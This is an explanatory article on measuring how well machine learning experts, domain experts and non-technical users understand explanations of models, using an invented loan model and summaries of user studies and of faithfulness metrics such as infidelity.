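# Measuring how well experts and non-technical users understand explained machine learning models

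## What an indicator of interpretability measures

Explainable machine learning is a field of computer science that tries to make the output of machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has tuned on past examples. Given a new case, such as a loan application or an X-ray, the model returns a prediction, which may be a category, a probability or an amount. Many models contain millions of internal numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why one applicant got a loan and another did not. An explanation is an account of how the model reached its prediction, in a form that a person can take in, such as a chart, a coloured image, a rule or a sentence. An explanation technique is the procedure that produces the explanation.

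Researchers have published many techniques for explaining machine learning models, and anyone choosing among them needs to know which work and for whom. An indicator of interpretability is a defined measurement that stands for some aspect of how well an explanation works. Some indicators come from calculation alone, while others come from what people do or say after seeing an explanation.

### A loan model and four families of explanation

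A hypothetical lender uses a model with three yes-or-no inputs, far fewer than a real credit model would have: high income (A), long credit history (B) and low debt (C). The model starts every applicant at 0.20 and adds 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C. It adds another 0.10 if the applicant has both A and C. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.55 or more.

| In the applicant's favour | Score | Decision |
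|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | Refuse |
| B | 0.30 | Refuse |
| C | 0.40 | Refuse |
| A | 0.50 | Refuse |
| B and C | 0.50 | Refuse |
| A and B | 0.60 | Approve |
| A and C | 0.80 | Approve |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | Approve |

Feature attribution techniques give each input a number for its share in one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order. For simpler arithmetic, the example here starts instead from an applicant with none of three favourable inputs (0.20) and explains the score of an applicant with all three (0.90). Income adds 0.30 if it is added before low debt and 0.40 if it is added after, so its share is the average, 0.35. By the same method,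 low debt gets 0.25 and credit history gets 0.10. The shares add up to 0.70, the difference between the two applicants' scores.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, another attribution technique. LIME randomly varies the case being explained, collects the model's predictions for the variants, and fits a simple weighted sum that matches the model near that case. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu; sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Attributions for images are often shown as heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced the prediction.

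Rule techniques state a condition that is enough for the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method that searches for an if-then rule, called an anchor, under which the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of variations of the case. For a model trained on Lending Club website data, one such rule predicted a bad loan for any borrower with a FICO credit score of 649 or below. In the invented model, "high income and low debt" is an anchor for approval, because applicants who meet both conditions score 0.80 or 0.90 regardless of credit history. The rule gives no information about applicants who don't meet its conditions.

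A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received one on £45,000. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. An applicant to the invented lender whose only advantage is a high income would get the loan if they had either lower debt or a longer credit history, though they could change only the debt this year.

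Example-based techniques show cases from the data instead of weights or rules. A lender might show a refused applicant the files of similar past applicants and the model's prediction for each.

### Why nobody can read understanding directly

People want understanding from all of these, but it has no single agreed definition. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* offers two: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can predict results without understanding their cause. For example, a clerk who memorises the table above will predict every decision correctly, perhaps without noticing that income counts for more alongside low debt. A recent framework, *GFGE* (2026), ties explainability to "a specified question and audience" and treats the benefit to the user as something to evaluate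 separately.

Under any of these definitions, understanding is a state of a person, so it cannot be measured directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, describe interpretability as a latent property. Researchers can change things that may influence it, such as the number of inputs, and measure things that it may influence, such as how well people predict the model's output. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) is one of the few works to consider whether a measure captures a cause or an effect of interpretability. The depth of a decision tree is a cause, since deeper trees are harder to follow, while speed in working out the model's answer and self-reported understanding are effects. Measuring a cause requires assuming that understanding will follow. An effect is more direct evidence of understanding,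 but other things can produce it. For example, an experienced loan officer may predict the model well with no explanation at all.

Making a model easier to interpret can also improve one outcome while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people to estimate apartment prices in New York. Four groups saw identical predictions from a model that used either two or eight inputs, with its workings either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. People who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an opaque eight-input model did, and visible workings made people less likely to correct the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. Measuring only how well people guessed the predictions would have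 missed both of these results. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the difference in correcting mistakes, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the extra detail had overloaded people.

People's ratings of how well they understand a system also may not match what they do. For this reason, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), which presents an experimental framework for testing counterfactual explanations, separates system understanding from subjective usability.

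Another difficulty is that real data usually has no answer key that gives the correct explanation, as the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out; researchers can only build something like one from simulated data. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heatmap for a photograph that a model has labelled as a bird. If the colours fall somewhere odd, the model may have relied on the wrong part of the picture, or the technique may have misreported a sound model, and the heatmap alone cannot show which. Sensible-looking colours can also mislead, since a faulty technique can produce a plausible heatmap for a flawed model. The invented loan model avoids this problem only because its whole rule is written out.

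### The six parts of an indicator

Researchers have used many proxies for understanding. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, lists five- or seven-point rating scales, tasks in which people work out what would change the prediction, and multiple-choice recall questions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) links the heavy use of subjective ratings to the difficulty of comparing techniques across studies. A figure such as "85% understanding" is of little use unless researchers say how they measured understanding.

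A complete indicator specifies six things: the audience, the question that the explanation should answer for that audience, the task that people (or a computer) carry out, the score, the baseline for comparison, and the pass mark. This list is more specific than general practice in software measurement but consistent with it. The ISO/IEC definition that the software vendor Squoring reproduces in its glossary ties an indicator to "defined information needs", which here means an audience and its question. The pass mark is an example of what the ISO/IEC/IEEE measurement standard *Systems and software engineering* (2017) calls "decision criteria", the thresholds or targets that show whether a result calls for action.

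The table below shows all six parts for the loan model alongside the portion of the *Anchors* user study that used census-style income data.

| Part | Loan model | *Anchors* user study |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Loan officers with no training in machine learning | 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course |
| Question | Which applicants will the model approve? | Whom will the model place above $50,000 a year? |
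| Task | See one explained decision, then predict the model's decision on ten new applications | See one explained prediction, then predict the model's output for ten unseen people, or answer "I don't know" |
| Score | Share of all ten predicted correctly | Share correct among the cases answered |
| Comparison baseline | Officers who see the decision without an explanation | The participants' own predictions before any explanation |
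| Pass mark | At least 80%, and at least 10 points above the baseline | None |

Suppose that officers with an explanation average 85% and those without one average 62%, so the explanation passes. If the officers without one had averaged 78%, the explanation would fail with the same 85%, because officers could have made most of the correct predictions from their knowledge of lending alone. Wachter and colleagues list three aims that an explanation can serve for the person affected: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a better result. Officers' accuracy at predicting approvals is poor evidence that an explanation serves any of these aims for refused applicants. To test the last aim, a study could ask applicants to name a change that would turn their refusal into an approval, then use the model to check each answer.

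In the student study, the ranking of the explanations depends on the score used. Participants were right in 54.8% of the cases they answered with no explanation, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. But they answered only 43.1% of the cases with an anchor, against 89.2% with LIME and 79.6% with no explanation. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough share of all cases predicted correctly, which is 61% with LIME, 43% with an anchor and 44% with no explanation. LIME does best on this score, and the anchor does no better than no explanation. The anchor does better than LIME on the share of all cases predicted wrongly, which is zero with an anchor and about 28% with LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues chose precision, the share of answered cases predicted correctly, because they hold that a person who is confidently wrong about a model does not understand it. That choice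 is reasonable where a wrong guess has serious consequences, but less so where the person has to act on every case. Because the study has no pass mark, it can rank the explanations by precision but cannot show whether any of them is good enough to use.

Software researchers also use the word "indicator" for a sign that a user needs an explanation. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) asked 66 people about software they had recently used, what had puzzled them, and what they did and felt at that moment. They catalogued 17 indicators in user behaviour, 8 in system events and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. Frequent indicators included navigating back and forth, with 44 reports, and cancelling an action. The catalogue is based on what people remembered and covers software in general, and nobody has yet shown how well the signs work in practice. A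 lender could use an indicator of need to decide when to offer an explanation, for instance when an applicant keeps switching between the refusal notice and the help page. To find out whether the explanation then helps, the lender needs an indicator of quality, the kind with the six parts above.

### Three levels of evaluation

The task used in an indicator of quality can be close to real use or far from it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed a three-level scheme that much of the field has since adopted.

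At the application-grounded level, real users carry out the real task. Radiologists might use fracture-detection software on X-rays, or loan officers might process actual applications with the explanation on screen, while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by people an important baseline here, so a technique should be compared with what a competent colleague could have said. Success at this level is strong evidence because it tests the system's intended purpose. These studies are slow and expensive, though, and professionals have little time to spare.

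Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). For example, a study could ask people who have never worked in a bank to predict the loan model's decisions. The approach suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under time pressure. However, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, warns that even slight differences between the simplified task and the real one may invalidate the findings.

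Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property as a proxy for quality. Examples are the depth of a decision tree, the number of inputs that an explanation mentions, and a formula for faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. By number of inputs, the anchor for the loan model (two) scores better than the SHAP chart (three). This count doesn't measure whether loan officers understand the anchor any better, so Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property. They also allow it for immature techniques and where experiments on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. If a paper claims that its method helps doctors, the method should be tested with doctors, or at least on a closely related task, but counting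 is enough for a paper on producing shorter rules.

Researchers usually evaluate explanations without people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those had run one, or 0.7% of the total. That percentage is probably too low, because the search would miss user studies whose titles and abstracts didn't use the expected terms. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which the same researchers cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users.

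The 128 studies also varied in quality. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with a plainly worse alternative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many tested tools meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists on college students, and many did not describe the participants' expertise, so readers cannot tell which audience the results apply to.

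## Who counts as an expert, and how each audience reads an explanation

Researchers commonly divide study participants into three groups by expertise. A machine learning expert builds or examines models. A domain expert, such as a doctor or loan officer, works professionally in the subject of the data. A non-technical user has no training in machine learning or data analysis. *ProfileXAI* (2025) presents a system that adapts its explanations to these three groups. Other schemes sort people by what they do with a model, or by several kinds of knowledge at once. The choice of scheme affects who takes part in a study and what researchers ask them to do.

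### Sorting people by expertise or by role

Mohseni et al. (2018) reviewed 226 papers and sorted people into three groups by expertise. AI novices use AI products in daily life but know little or nothing about machine learning. Data experts, who include data scientists and domain experts, use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research. AI experts design algorithms and explanation techniques.

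In this scheme, novices want to know how a system works, whether to rely on it, whether it is biased and what it does with their data. Data experts inspect models for faults, tune them and choose between them. AI experts study how models learn, and debug them. Researchers also tend to evaluate with controlled experiments for novices, case studies for domain experts, and calculations for the techniques that AI experts design. Mohseni et al. say they separate the groups mainly to organise the literature, and they expect priorities to vary from project to project.

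Role-based schemes group people by their relationship to the model. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scheme by Hind and colleagues with four roles. Builders want to check that the system is sound. Decision-makers, such as physicians and judges, want reasons to rely on its output. People affected by the decisions, such as patients and loan applicants, want to know whether they were treated fairly and what might change the result. Regulators want to keep citizens safe.

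Some people fit neither kind of scheme well. Under Mohseni et al.'s scheme, a radiologist who reads X-rays with fracture-detection software and a statistician who analyses the hospital's records are both data experts. The radiologist can judge whether a highlighted shadow is a fracture, and the statistician can judge whether the highlighting is reliable, so an explanation that suits one may be useless to the other. Classifying the radiologist by role, as a decision-maker like a judge or a loan officer, shows why she wants an explanation but not what vocabulary she understands. Broader roles are even less informative. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that the role of model "consumer" covers both doctors and patients.

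An auditor who cannot code might have to check whether a lender's model complies with the law. If designers classified her by her knowledge of machine learning, they would consider her a novice and give her the kind of simple explanation that suits the user of a shopping site. Yet she may need to examine individual loan refusals in detail, which role-based schemes mostly treat as a builder's need. Classifying her as a regulator would describe her purpose correctly but leave out that she can't run the builders' tools.

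Suppose the lender turns down a data scientist's own application. Classed as an AI expert, she would get tools for debugging a model she can't access. Classed as an affected person, she would get a plain letter, although she could use much more information. She knows more about AI than most loan applicants, but like them she wants to find out whether the decision was fair and what would reverse it. Both kinds of scheme fail in her case because they use a single label to infer both what a person knows and what that person needs.

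### A grid of knowledge, with needs kept apart

Suresh and colleagues record people's knowledge separately from their needs, and divide knowledge into three types. Formal knowledge is theory that people learn through long study. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, gained through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge comes from taking part in something, and includes memories, habits and values. Each type can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the milieu, meaning the physical and social setting in which people encounter the model.

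The table gives an example of each combination for a lender. The numbers show how many of the 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues coded mention people with that kind of knowledge.

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model (15) | Fitting a model with standard software (23) | A feel for which settings usually work (2) |
| Data domain | Lending law and the theory of credit risk (19) | Processing applications (17) | Memories of borrowers who failed to repay (12) |
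| Milieu | The history of redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines (4) | Everyday use of recommendation systems and virtual assistants (10) | Having applied for loans oneself (13) |

The second list groups people's needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as debugging the model, justifying a decision to someone else, or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable. Anyone can have any of these needs. For example, a patient might spot an error that the developers missed, and a lawyer or an activist might contest a decision about somebody else.

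The grid describes the hard cases better. The radiologist has all three types of knowledge in the data domain, and long use of diagnostic software may have given her some instrumental knowledge of machine learning too. The auditor has formal knowledge of lending law but little or no knowledge of machine learning, and the auditor's objective is to check compliance. The data scientist has formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning and personal knowledge of borrowing as an applicant, but she may not know how lenders define a long credit history. Her objective is to contest the decision or to learn what to do next.

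The number of papers in each cell also shows which groups and goals researchers have neglected. Only four of the 58 papers mention people with formal knowledge of the social setting, such as ethicists. Debugging a model and justifying a decision each appear in 21 papers, while contesting a decision appears in seven, which mostly argue for the need on legal grounds instead of building something to meet it.

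Suresh and colleagues suggest using the grid to choose substitutes when the intended users are hard to recruit. Medical students could stand in for doctors because they share formal medical knowledge. This is reasonable for tasks that depend on theory, but riskier when understanding an explanation depends on years of practice, which students don't have. Testing loan explanations on people whose experience with money and banks differs from the applicants' is also risky for this reason.

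The grid is unwieldy for forming groups, though. If a person either has or lacks each of the nine kinds of knowledge, there are 512 possible profiles, and the grid has no scale for how much of each kind a person has. Suresh and colleagues also found personal knowledge the hardest to define, partly because it crosses the boundary between domain and milieu. The grid therefore works better as a checklist for describing participants than as a set of audiences to compare. A study of loan officers could still use the three ordinary groups if it reports which of the nine kinds of knowledge its officers have.

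None of these schemes accounts for whether a person can see the explanation. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user evaluations, of which 29 involved domain experts, 33 general or non-expert users, and 17 both technical and non-technical people. Only one included participants who reported a visual impairment. SHAP appeared in 33 of the papers and LIME in 30. Researchers usually present both as charts, so a blind loan officer with every kind of knowledge in the grid may still be unable to read the explanation.

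### How studies decide who is an expert

Job titles are the quickest evidence of expertise. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), the expert group consisted of doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology, so it combined trainees with senior specialists. Most of the 104 people in the lay group were university staff or students, who are probably more used to charts than the general public. The five people included in the results of *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and a master's student in physiotherapy. A difference between "experts" and "lay people" in studies like these could come from medical knowledge, seniority or general education.

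Many researchers ask people to rate their own expertise instead. For *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people rated themselves on a five-point scale from no experience to expert, then answered questions about how a model's inputs affected its predictions. With one type of model, the correlation between self-rated expertise and the accuracy of their answers was slightly negative, at −0.29, though with so few people it could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Researchers cannot tell from self-ratings alone whether the ratings measured skill poorly or the skill did not help with this task.

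People also have reasons to misreport their background. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an online study for people with no formal background in AI, which paid $12 for completing it and $0.14 to people screened out by the entry questions. Four participants submitted the questionnaire repeatedly, changing their reported AI background until they qualified. The researchers noticed the repeated submissions and excluded these participants, but they would not have detected anyone who gave a false answer on the first attempt.

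A knowledge test is harder to fake than a self-rating. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) used both in *The Who in XAI*, along with a question about AI classes. They wrote the test with the staff of a university AI course. People in the AI group had to score at least four out of five on the test and rate their own AI knowledge at least three out of five. People in the comparison group had to report no knowledge of programming or AI and no AI classes. This produces two clearly different groups but leaves out everyone in between, including most professionals who have picked up some machine learning at work. A test of AI knowledge also doesn't measure whether someone understands the subject of the data.

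Rossberg and colleagues address part of that gap by measuring how well a group of people understands each input to a model. If a lender explains a refusal by "low income", most applicants will know what that means, but they may not understand "low character", even when the explanation technique has correctly identified the input that mattered. The researchers developed an eight-item questionnaire for numerical inputs and a nine-item one for categorical inputs. Every input gets a score, so a designer can rank the inputs and prefer the understandable ones when building the model. The researchers also reviewed earlier interviews with users, which had shown that people want to know how an input is measured and what range of values is normal.

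Rossberg and colleagues tested the questionnaires with confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical check on whether answers to the items group together as the designers intended, and found a good fit. The fit is evidence that the questionnaires are coherent, but the analysis does not measure whether people do better with explanations built from high-scoring inputs. A lender would also want to check answers against facts, since an applicant may feel sure what "credit history" means but count accounts that the lender ignores.

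### Why two groups trusted the same numbers

Ehsan and colleagues compared two groups to test how a background in AI changes people's reactions to explanations. The AI group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at an American university, and the other was 83 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All were adults aged 25 or under, and the groups did not differ detectably in age or level of education.

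Participants imagined being explorers trapped on another planet who depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves. One gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, such as "I will stand still". The third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

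The numbers were real outputs of the program that controlled all three robots. The program had learned by trial and error to estimate the reward that each possible action would bring in each situation, and it always took the action with the highest estimate. The numbers therefore showed which action had the highest estimate but not why. Nobody told the participants what the numbers were.

After watching, participants ranked the robots on five qualities, with no ties allowed, and wrote down their reasons. The table shows the statistically detectable differences within each group.

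| Quality | AI background | No AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons first, then actions, then numbers | Reasons and actions level, both above numbers |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, both above numbers |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons first, actions and numbers level | Reasons and actions level, both above numbers |
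| Friendliness | Reasons first, then actions, then numbers | Reasons first, then actions, then numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons first, then numbers, then actions | No detectable difference |

The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announced actions, yet they thought the robot with the numbers was the more intelligent of the two. In their written reasons, they took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was running, although all three robots used the same one. Many also thought they could use the numbers to find faults, now or later. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number, even though the students had already sat exams on this type of learning program.

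People without an AI background trusted numbers for nearly the opposite reason. Some judged the robot intelligent because they could not understand it, and others associated numbers with precision. In other parts of the rankings, they preferred the robot that announced its actions. Ehsan and colleagues had included that robot as a baseline that explained nothing, but these participants valued the confirmation that it was doing what it said.

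Across all five qualities, participants without an AI background had about twice the AI students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that announced its actions. The AI students had about twice the other group's odds of giving a higher rank to the robot with numbers, and almost nine times the odds on understandability alone. These findings are not independent, because in a forced ranking one robot can rise only if another falls. Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, and their rankings of it did not differ detectably.

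The study is good evidence that the form of an explanation can change how intelligent a system seems, since the robots differed in nothing else. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training in AI, because students and paid online workers may differ in other ways, such as their interest in technology, and third-year students are not experienced engineers. Participants only ranked the robots and gave reasons, so the study did not measure how well either group could predict what a robot would do.

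### Mycologists and students read the same charts

Domain knowledge also changes how people read an explanation. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, interviewed people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. They trained it on a public dataset of 61,069 specimens from 173 species, some of them artificially generated, and it reached 99.97% accuracy. Participants thought aloud as they looked through slides showing statistics about the data, along with SHAP, LIME, anchor and counterfactual explanations.

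The paper's abstract lists 39 participants, but the researchers list 40 transcripts, 13 from domain experts and 27 from students. The experts included academics, owners of a mushroom-growing business and amateurs who run popular online channels or identification groups. Most held an official Polish certificate in identifying mushrooms. The certificate is better evidence of skill than a job title, and it let the researchers include amateurs whom a job title would have excluded. The students studied computer science or the social sciences and humanities. Chart-reading ability varied among both experts and students.

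For each chart, the researchers asked what it showed about telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Every expert answered that it depends on the species, and many then stopped reading the charts. Some could not follow a chart and talked about mushroom biology instead, while others refused to interpret it because the data shown would not identify a species. Ten of the 13 experts offered theories of how the model had assigned mushrooms to species or how better data could improve it. The experts used the explanations mainly to inspect the dataset, and they discarded any that clashed with what they knew.

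The students, by contrast, worked at deciphering the charts but rarely connected them to real mushrooms, so most could not judge whether the explanations made biological sense. Computer science students talked more about comprehensibility, trust and discrepancies, and more often expressed confusion. Social science and humanities students talked more about colour and layout, and more often sounded uncertain, tired or nervous. Skill in reading charts made no significant difference to how students interpreted the explanations. A few students said they would abandon their own knowledge of mushrooms in favour of the AI, though their teachers were running the study, which may have influenced what they said.

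When students rearranged the slides and discarded unhelpful ones, nobody discarded the anchors. Most left them at the end as a summary. Four students from the social sciences and humanities moved them forward so that the audience would reach something readable sooner.

The results of a short questionnaire differed from those of the interviews. Students without a technical background rated the explanations as rather incomprehensible, while computer science students and mycologists both rated them as rather understandable. However, the recordings show that the mycologists often had not tried to work out what the model was doing. A domain expert who rates an explanation as understandable may mean that the subject is familiar.

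Bobek and colleagues counted themes in what people said without marking answers right or wrong, so their results describe how people read explanations, not how well they read them. The experts took part by video call and the students in person, but the experts focused on species so consistently that the setting alone is unlikely to explain it.

### Explanations written for a particular reader

If audiences read explanations so differently, an obvious remedy is to write a version for each. Language models make this easy, but a version labelled "for non-experts" may not differ much from the others. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers could tell the versions apart in *Mind the Prompt*. Their system explains plans rather than predictions, and the plans assign tasks to robots and people on a construction site and on a farm. The three reader profiles are familiar: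 AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts.

The researchers generated 72 explanations, 36 for each setting, covering every combination of three profiles, two levels of detail, two tones and three formats. Five academics with a background in computer science read all of them and chose the profile each explanation seemed to be for, or answered "unsure". They matched 49.8% correctly for the construction site and 62.4% for the farm. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

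| Intended reader | Construction site | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Domain expert | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-expert | 36.7% | 23.3% |

Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise in both settings, and in the farm setting, readers did worse than guessing. (The figures by profile average 45% and 57%, lower than the overall figures, perhaps because those leave out "unsure" answers.) Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" made every text sound as if it were written for AI experts. Their own instructions probably contributed. The template asked for an explanation of the Pareto front, the plans with the best trade-offs between cost and chance of success, for every reader. Because the test covered every combination, half of the texts for non-experts also came from instructions that demanded a precise, technical tone. The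 result is therefore better evidence of how easily other instructions cancel out a profile than of what language models can do for non-experts.

The percentages are rough because they come from only five readers, none of them from finance. A separate survey of 32 people measured whether explanations improved after the system adapted them to each person's stated preferences. In the construction setting, scores for detail, tone and format rose more often than they fell among the 15 AI experts and the 13 non-experts. Among the four domain experts, seven scores fell and three rose, too few to generalise from.

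*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) used three language models as readers, and they matched every explanation to its intended audience. The five academics read different texts, so the results are not directly comparable, and the researchers consider the task relatively simple for such models. Success at this task shows only that the texts contain signs of their intended audience, not that they help that audience understand.

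In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations while playing the roles of different users. The "end user" generally gave the lowest ratings, and the "ML developer" and "data scientist" tended to give higher ones. Role accounted for an estimated 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity but only 7% in ratings of faithfulness. Bobek and colleagues' two groups of students fit this pattern of ratings rising with technical skill, but the mycologists do not, since they rated the explanations as understandable although they had no particular training in machine learning. Simulated users may be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but they cannot replace real users.

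### What an indicator has to allow for in each audience

The mycologists fell back on what they already knew, and loan officers who do the same can predict many decisions without an explanation. An indicator for domain experts therefore needs test cases on which that knowledge gives the wrong answer. Suppose that loan officers habitually approve people with low debt and a long credit history, whatever their income. The invented lender's model gives such applicants 0.50 and refuses them if their income isn't high. If two of ten test applicants are refused this way, and the officers' habits match the model on the other eight, an officer who ignores the explanation scores 80%, and reading it could correct only two answers. With five such applicants out of ten, the same officer scores 50%, and reading the explanation could correct five. The test should also ask officers to predict what the model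 will do, because asking who deserves a loan invites them to use their own judgement.

Machine learning experts are more likely to read too much into an explanation. An applicant with all three advantages scores 0.90, and the SHAP chart attributes 0.35 of that to high income. An expert might subtract to predict the applicant's score without the high income and get 0.55, just enough for approval. The model's actual score would be 0.50, a refusal, because losing the high income also loses the bonus for combining it with low debt, and SHAP had split that bonus between the two inputs. The chart alone isn't enough to work this out. A test for this audience should therefore include questions that the explanation can't answer and offer "the chart does not show this" as a choice. If the explanation is supposed to help with debugging, the test should contain a real fault to find, since the AI students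 in Ehsan and colleagues' study expected to debug with numbers that most of them could not interpret.

For non-technical users, a good impression of the system is especially poor evidence of understanding, because some people take their own confusion as a sign of the system's intelligence. Researchers also need to check whether people understand the inputs before blaming the explanation. Suppose that 100 refused applicants each try to name a change that would get them approved, and 60 succeed. A separate question shows that 40 of the 100 misunderstood what the lender means by "long credit history". Of the 60 who understood the term, 48 (80%) named a correct change, compared with only 12 (30%) of the 40 who misunderstood it. The overall rate of 60% would make the explanation look mediocre for everyone. The difference between the groups suggests that the lender should first explain the term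 better, since another explanation technique that used the same words would probably confuse the same people.

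## Indicators computed from the model alone

Tests like these take time and require loan officers and applicants. A program can instead calculate an indicator from the explanation and, usually, the model. Researchers can then score thousands of explanations and repeat the calculation whenever the model changes. Dembinsky and colleagues selected 362 publications that proposed such an indicator or a variant of one, and merged the indicators into 41 groups.

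### Seven criteria

Each group measures one or more of seven criteria. "Fidelity" is the researchers' word for faithfulness.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example from the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short | A rule has two conditions instead of five |
| Plausibility | It matches what people expect | The chart ranks income first, as loan officers would |
| Coverage | The technique can explain every case | The search finds a rule for every applicant |
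| Fidelity | It reflects the model's actual reasoning | The inputs with the longest bars affect the score most |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | Two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical charts |
| Consistency | The same case always gets the same explanation | Running LIME twice on one applicant gives the same weights |
| Efficiency | The technique is fast and works with many models | The chart appears while the officer opens the file |

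Parsimony and plausibility concern how people take in an explanation, and the other five concern its technical soundness. Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly and 12 measure plausibility, while coverage and consistency have two each and efficiency has one. These counts are a poor guide to importance. Researchers can measure efficiency by timing a program, but they have no agreed way to measure fidelity, so they keep proposing new measures.

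Dembinsky and colleagues rank fidelity first, because an explanation that need not be true of the model can be completely arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They expect the order to vary with the use. They also recommend considering the criteria together, because a trivial explanation can do very well on some of them. For example, a heatmap that colours the whole photograph includes everything that mattered to the model. A technique that names the same concept for every input produces short, consistent and continuous explanations, but they contain no information about any particular input.

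The indicators also differ in how much access they require. Thirteen groups use only the explanation and the input, and another 13 also observe the model's outputs or internal activity. Seven change the input, six change the model, and two need specially prepared data or models. Nearly all the indicators of parsimony and plausibility are in groups that change neither the input nor the model. Counting the conditions in a rule, for example, doesn't involve the model, so a false rule with two conditions gets the same score as a true rule of the same length.

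The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known answer. In 50 of these, researchers built artificial data in which they knew what determined the label. Such data can test fidelity. The other 69 used answers marked by people, which test plausibility. Suppose loan officers mark credit history as the most important input, but the invented model gives it the least weight. A faithful chart would score badly, and a faulty technique that always put credit history first would score well.

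### Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Many faithfulness measures change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. In the formulas below, x is the case being explained and s(x) is the model's score for x.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a feature attribution as a forecast of how the score will change. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of that forecast:

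infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change subtracted from the input. The predicted fall in the score is φ · I, the sum of each attribution multiplied by the change in its input. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

The hypothetical lender's model gives a score of 0.90 to an applicant with high income, long credit history and low debt. The SHAP chart assigns these inputs 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25. Another chart could show how much the score falls when each input is removed on its own, which is 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30.

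| Infidelity | Removing one input at a time | Removing all three at once |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Rival chart | 0 | 0.0100 |

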